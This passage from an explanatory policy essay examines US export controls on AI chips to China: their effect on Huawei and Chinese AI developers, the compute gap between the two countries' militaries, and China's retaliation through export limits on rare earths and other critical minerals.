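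The export controls do correlate with China's efforts to make its own AI chips, but those efforts began earlier. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The Chinese government also restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025, just after the United States had allowed their sale again, so unrestricted sales might not have kept Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia for long.

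McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep the controls because Huawei can't catch up. The strongest evidence for his view is how few AI chips Huawei makes. Controls on AI chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but separate controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips it can supply. If the United States had restricted only finished chips, critics who say the controls help Huawei would probably have been right.

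Chinese developers have also said that the controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Some Chinese companies have paid smugglers double the usual price or rented data centres in Osaka, which they wouldn't have done if they had enough chips.

China's models are nevertheless only six to nine months behind American ones, according to estimates US senators cited in a letter to the Commerce Department in November 2026. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, waiting six to nine months cuts the requirement by 40% to 54%. A Chinese company with half as much training compute as an American rival could therefore stay about eight months behind it. A country with a tenth of the world's compute can give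 one or two companies that much, but it can't supply hundreds of companies or serve as many users.

### A slower industry and an armed military

Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, argued that year that export controls were unlikely to stop China from using AI as a weapon. The amounts of compute required support his view for most of the weapons discussed so far. Training a drone's recognition software takes one AI chip a few days, and Russia got the modules to run such software despite broader sanctions than China faces. Even a 10^26 FLOP training run would use only about 1% of China's compute, by ChinaTalk's estimate. China's government could requisition that much for a military project it considered important enough.

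One reply is that scale matters in war. In the earlier example, running ten thousand copies of a language model around the clock to probe networks or read intercepted messages took about 900 chips, so a million copies would take 90,000. An army with seven times as many chips as its opponent could search for flaws in seven times as many systems, or repair its own sooner. The argument is most convincing for cyber operations and intelligence, where more compute gets more work done almost immediately. It is much less convincing for drones, because an army with too few airframes or explosives gains little from another data centre.

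National totals exaggerate the American advantage because neither military gets all of its country's chips. On Epoch AI's figures of 72% for the United States and 10% for China, the Chinese military would have more compute than the American one if it took a fifth of its country's chips and the American military took a fiftieth. China could do that during a short war, but it would badly hurt Chinese companies. Export controls make the choice harder because China's AI industry can't easily replace the chips it loses to the military.

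The controls have therefore probably done more to slow China's AI industry than its weapons development. A weaker industry does give the army worse models a few years later, but a government that wants to stop a particular missile or drone can't rely on that indirect effect.

### Retaliation through rare earths

China can also withhold exports. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in radar, night-vision equipment and ammunition.

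Rare earths gave China more leverage. These metals go into strong magnets for motors, missiles and aircraft, and China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in response to US tariffs, and in May Ford had to close a Chicago car factory for a week because it lacked magnets. In July Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to resume H20 sales to the agreement that restarted magnet exports.

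On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on it, which would have made it harder for a listed firm to buy through a subsidiary. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths and said that it would generally refuse licences for foreign military users. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three weeks later, and each government suspended its new measures for a year. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) sets out the American suspension.

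The United States is now trying to replace China as its supplier of rare earths, just as China is trying to replace Nvidia. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. The company planned to start production at a larger magnet factory in 2028, so American arms makers will depend at least partly on Chinese export licences until then.
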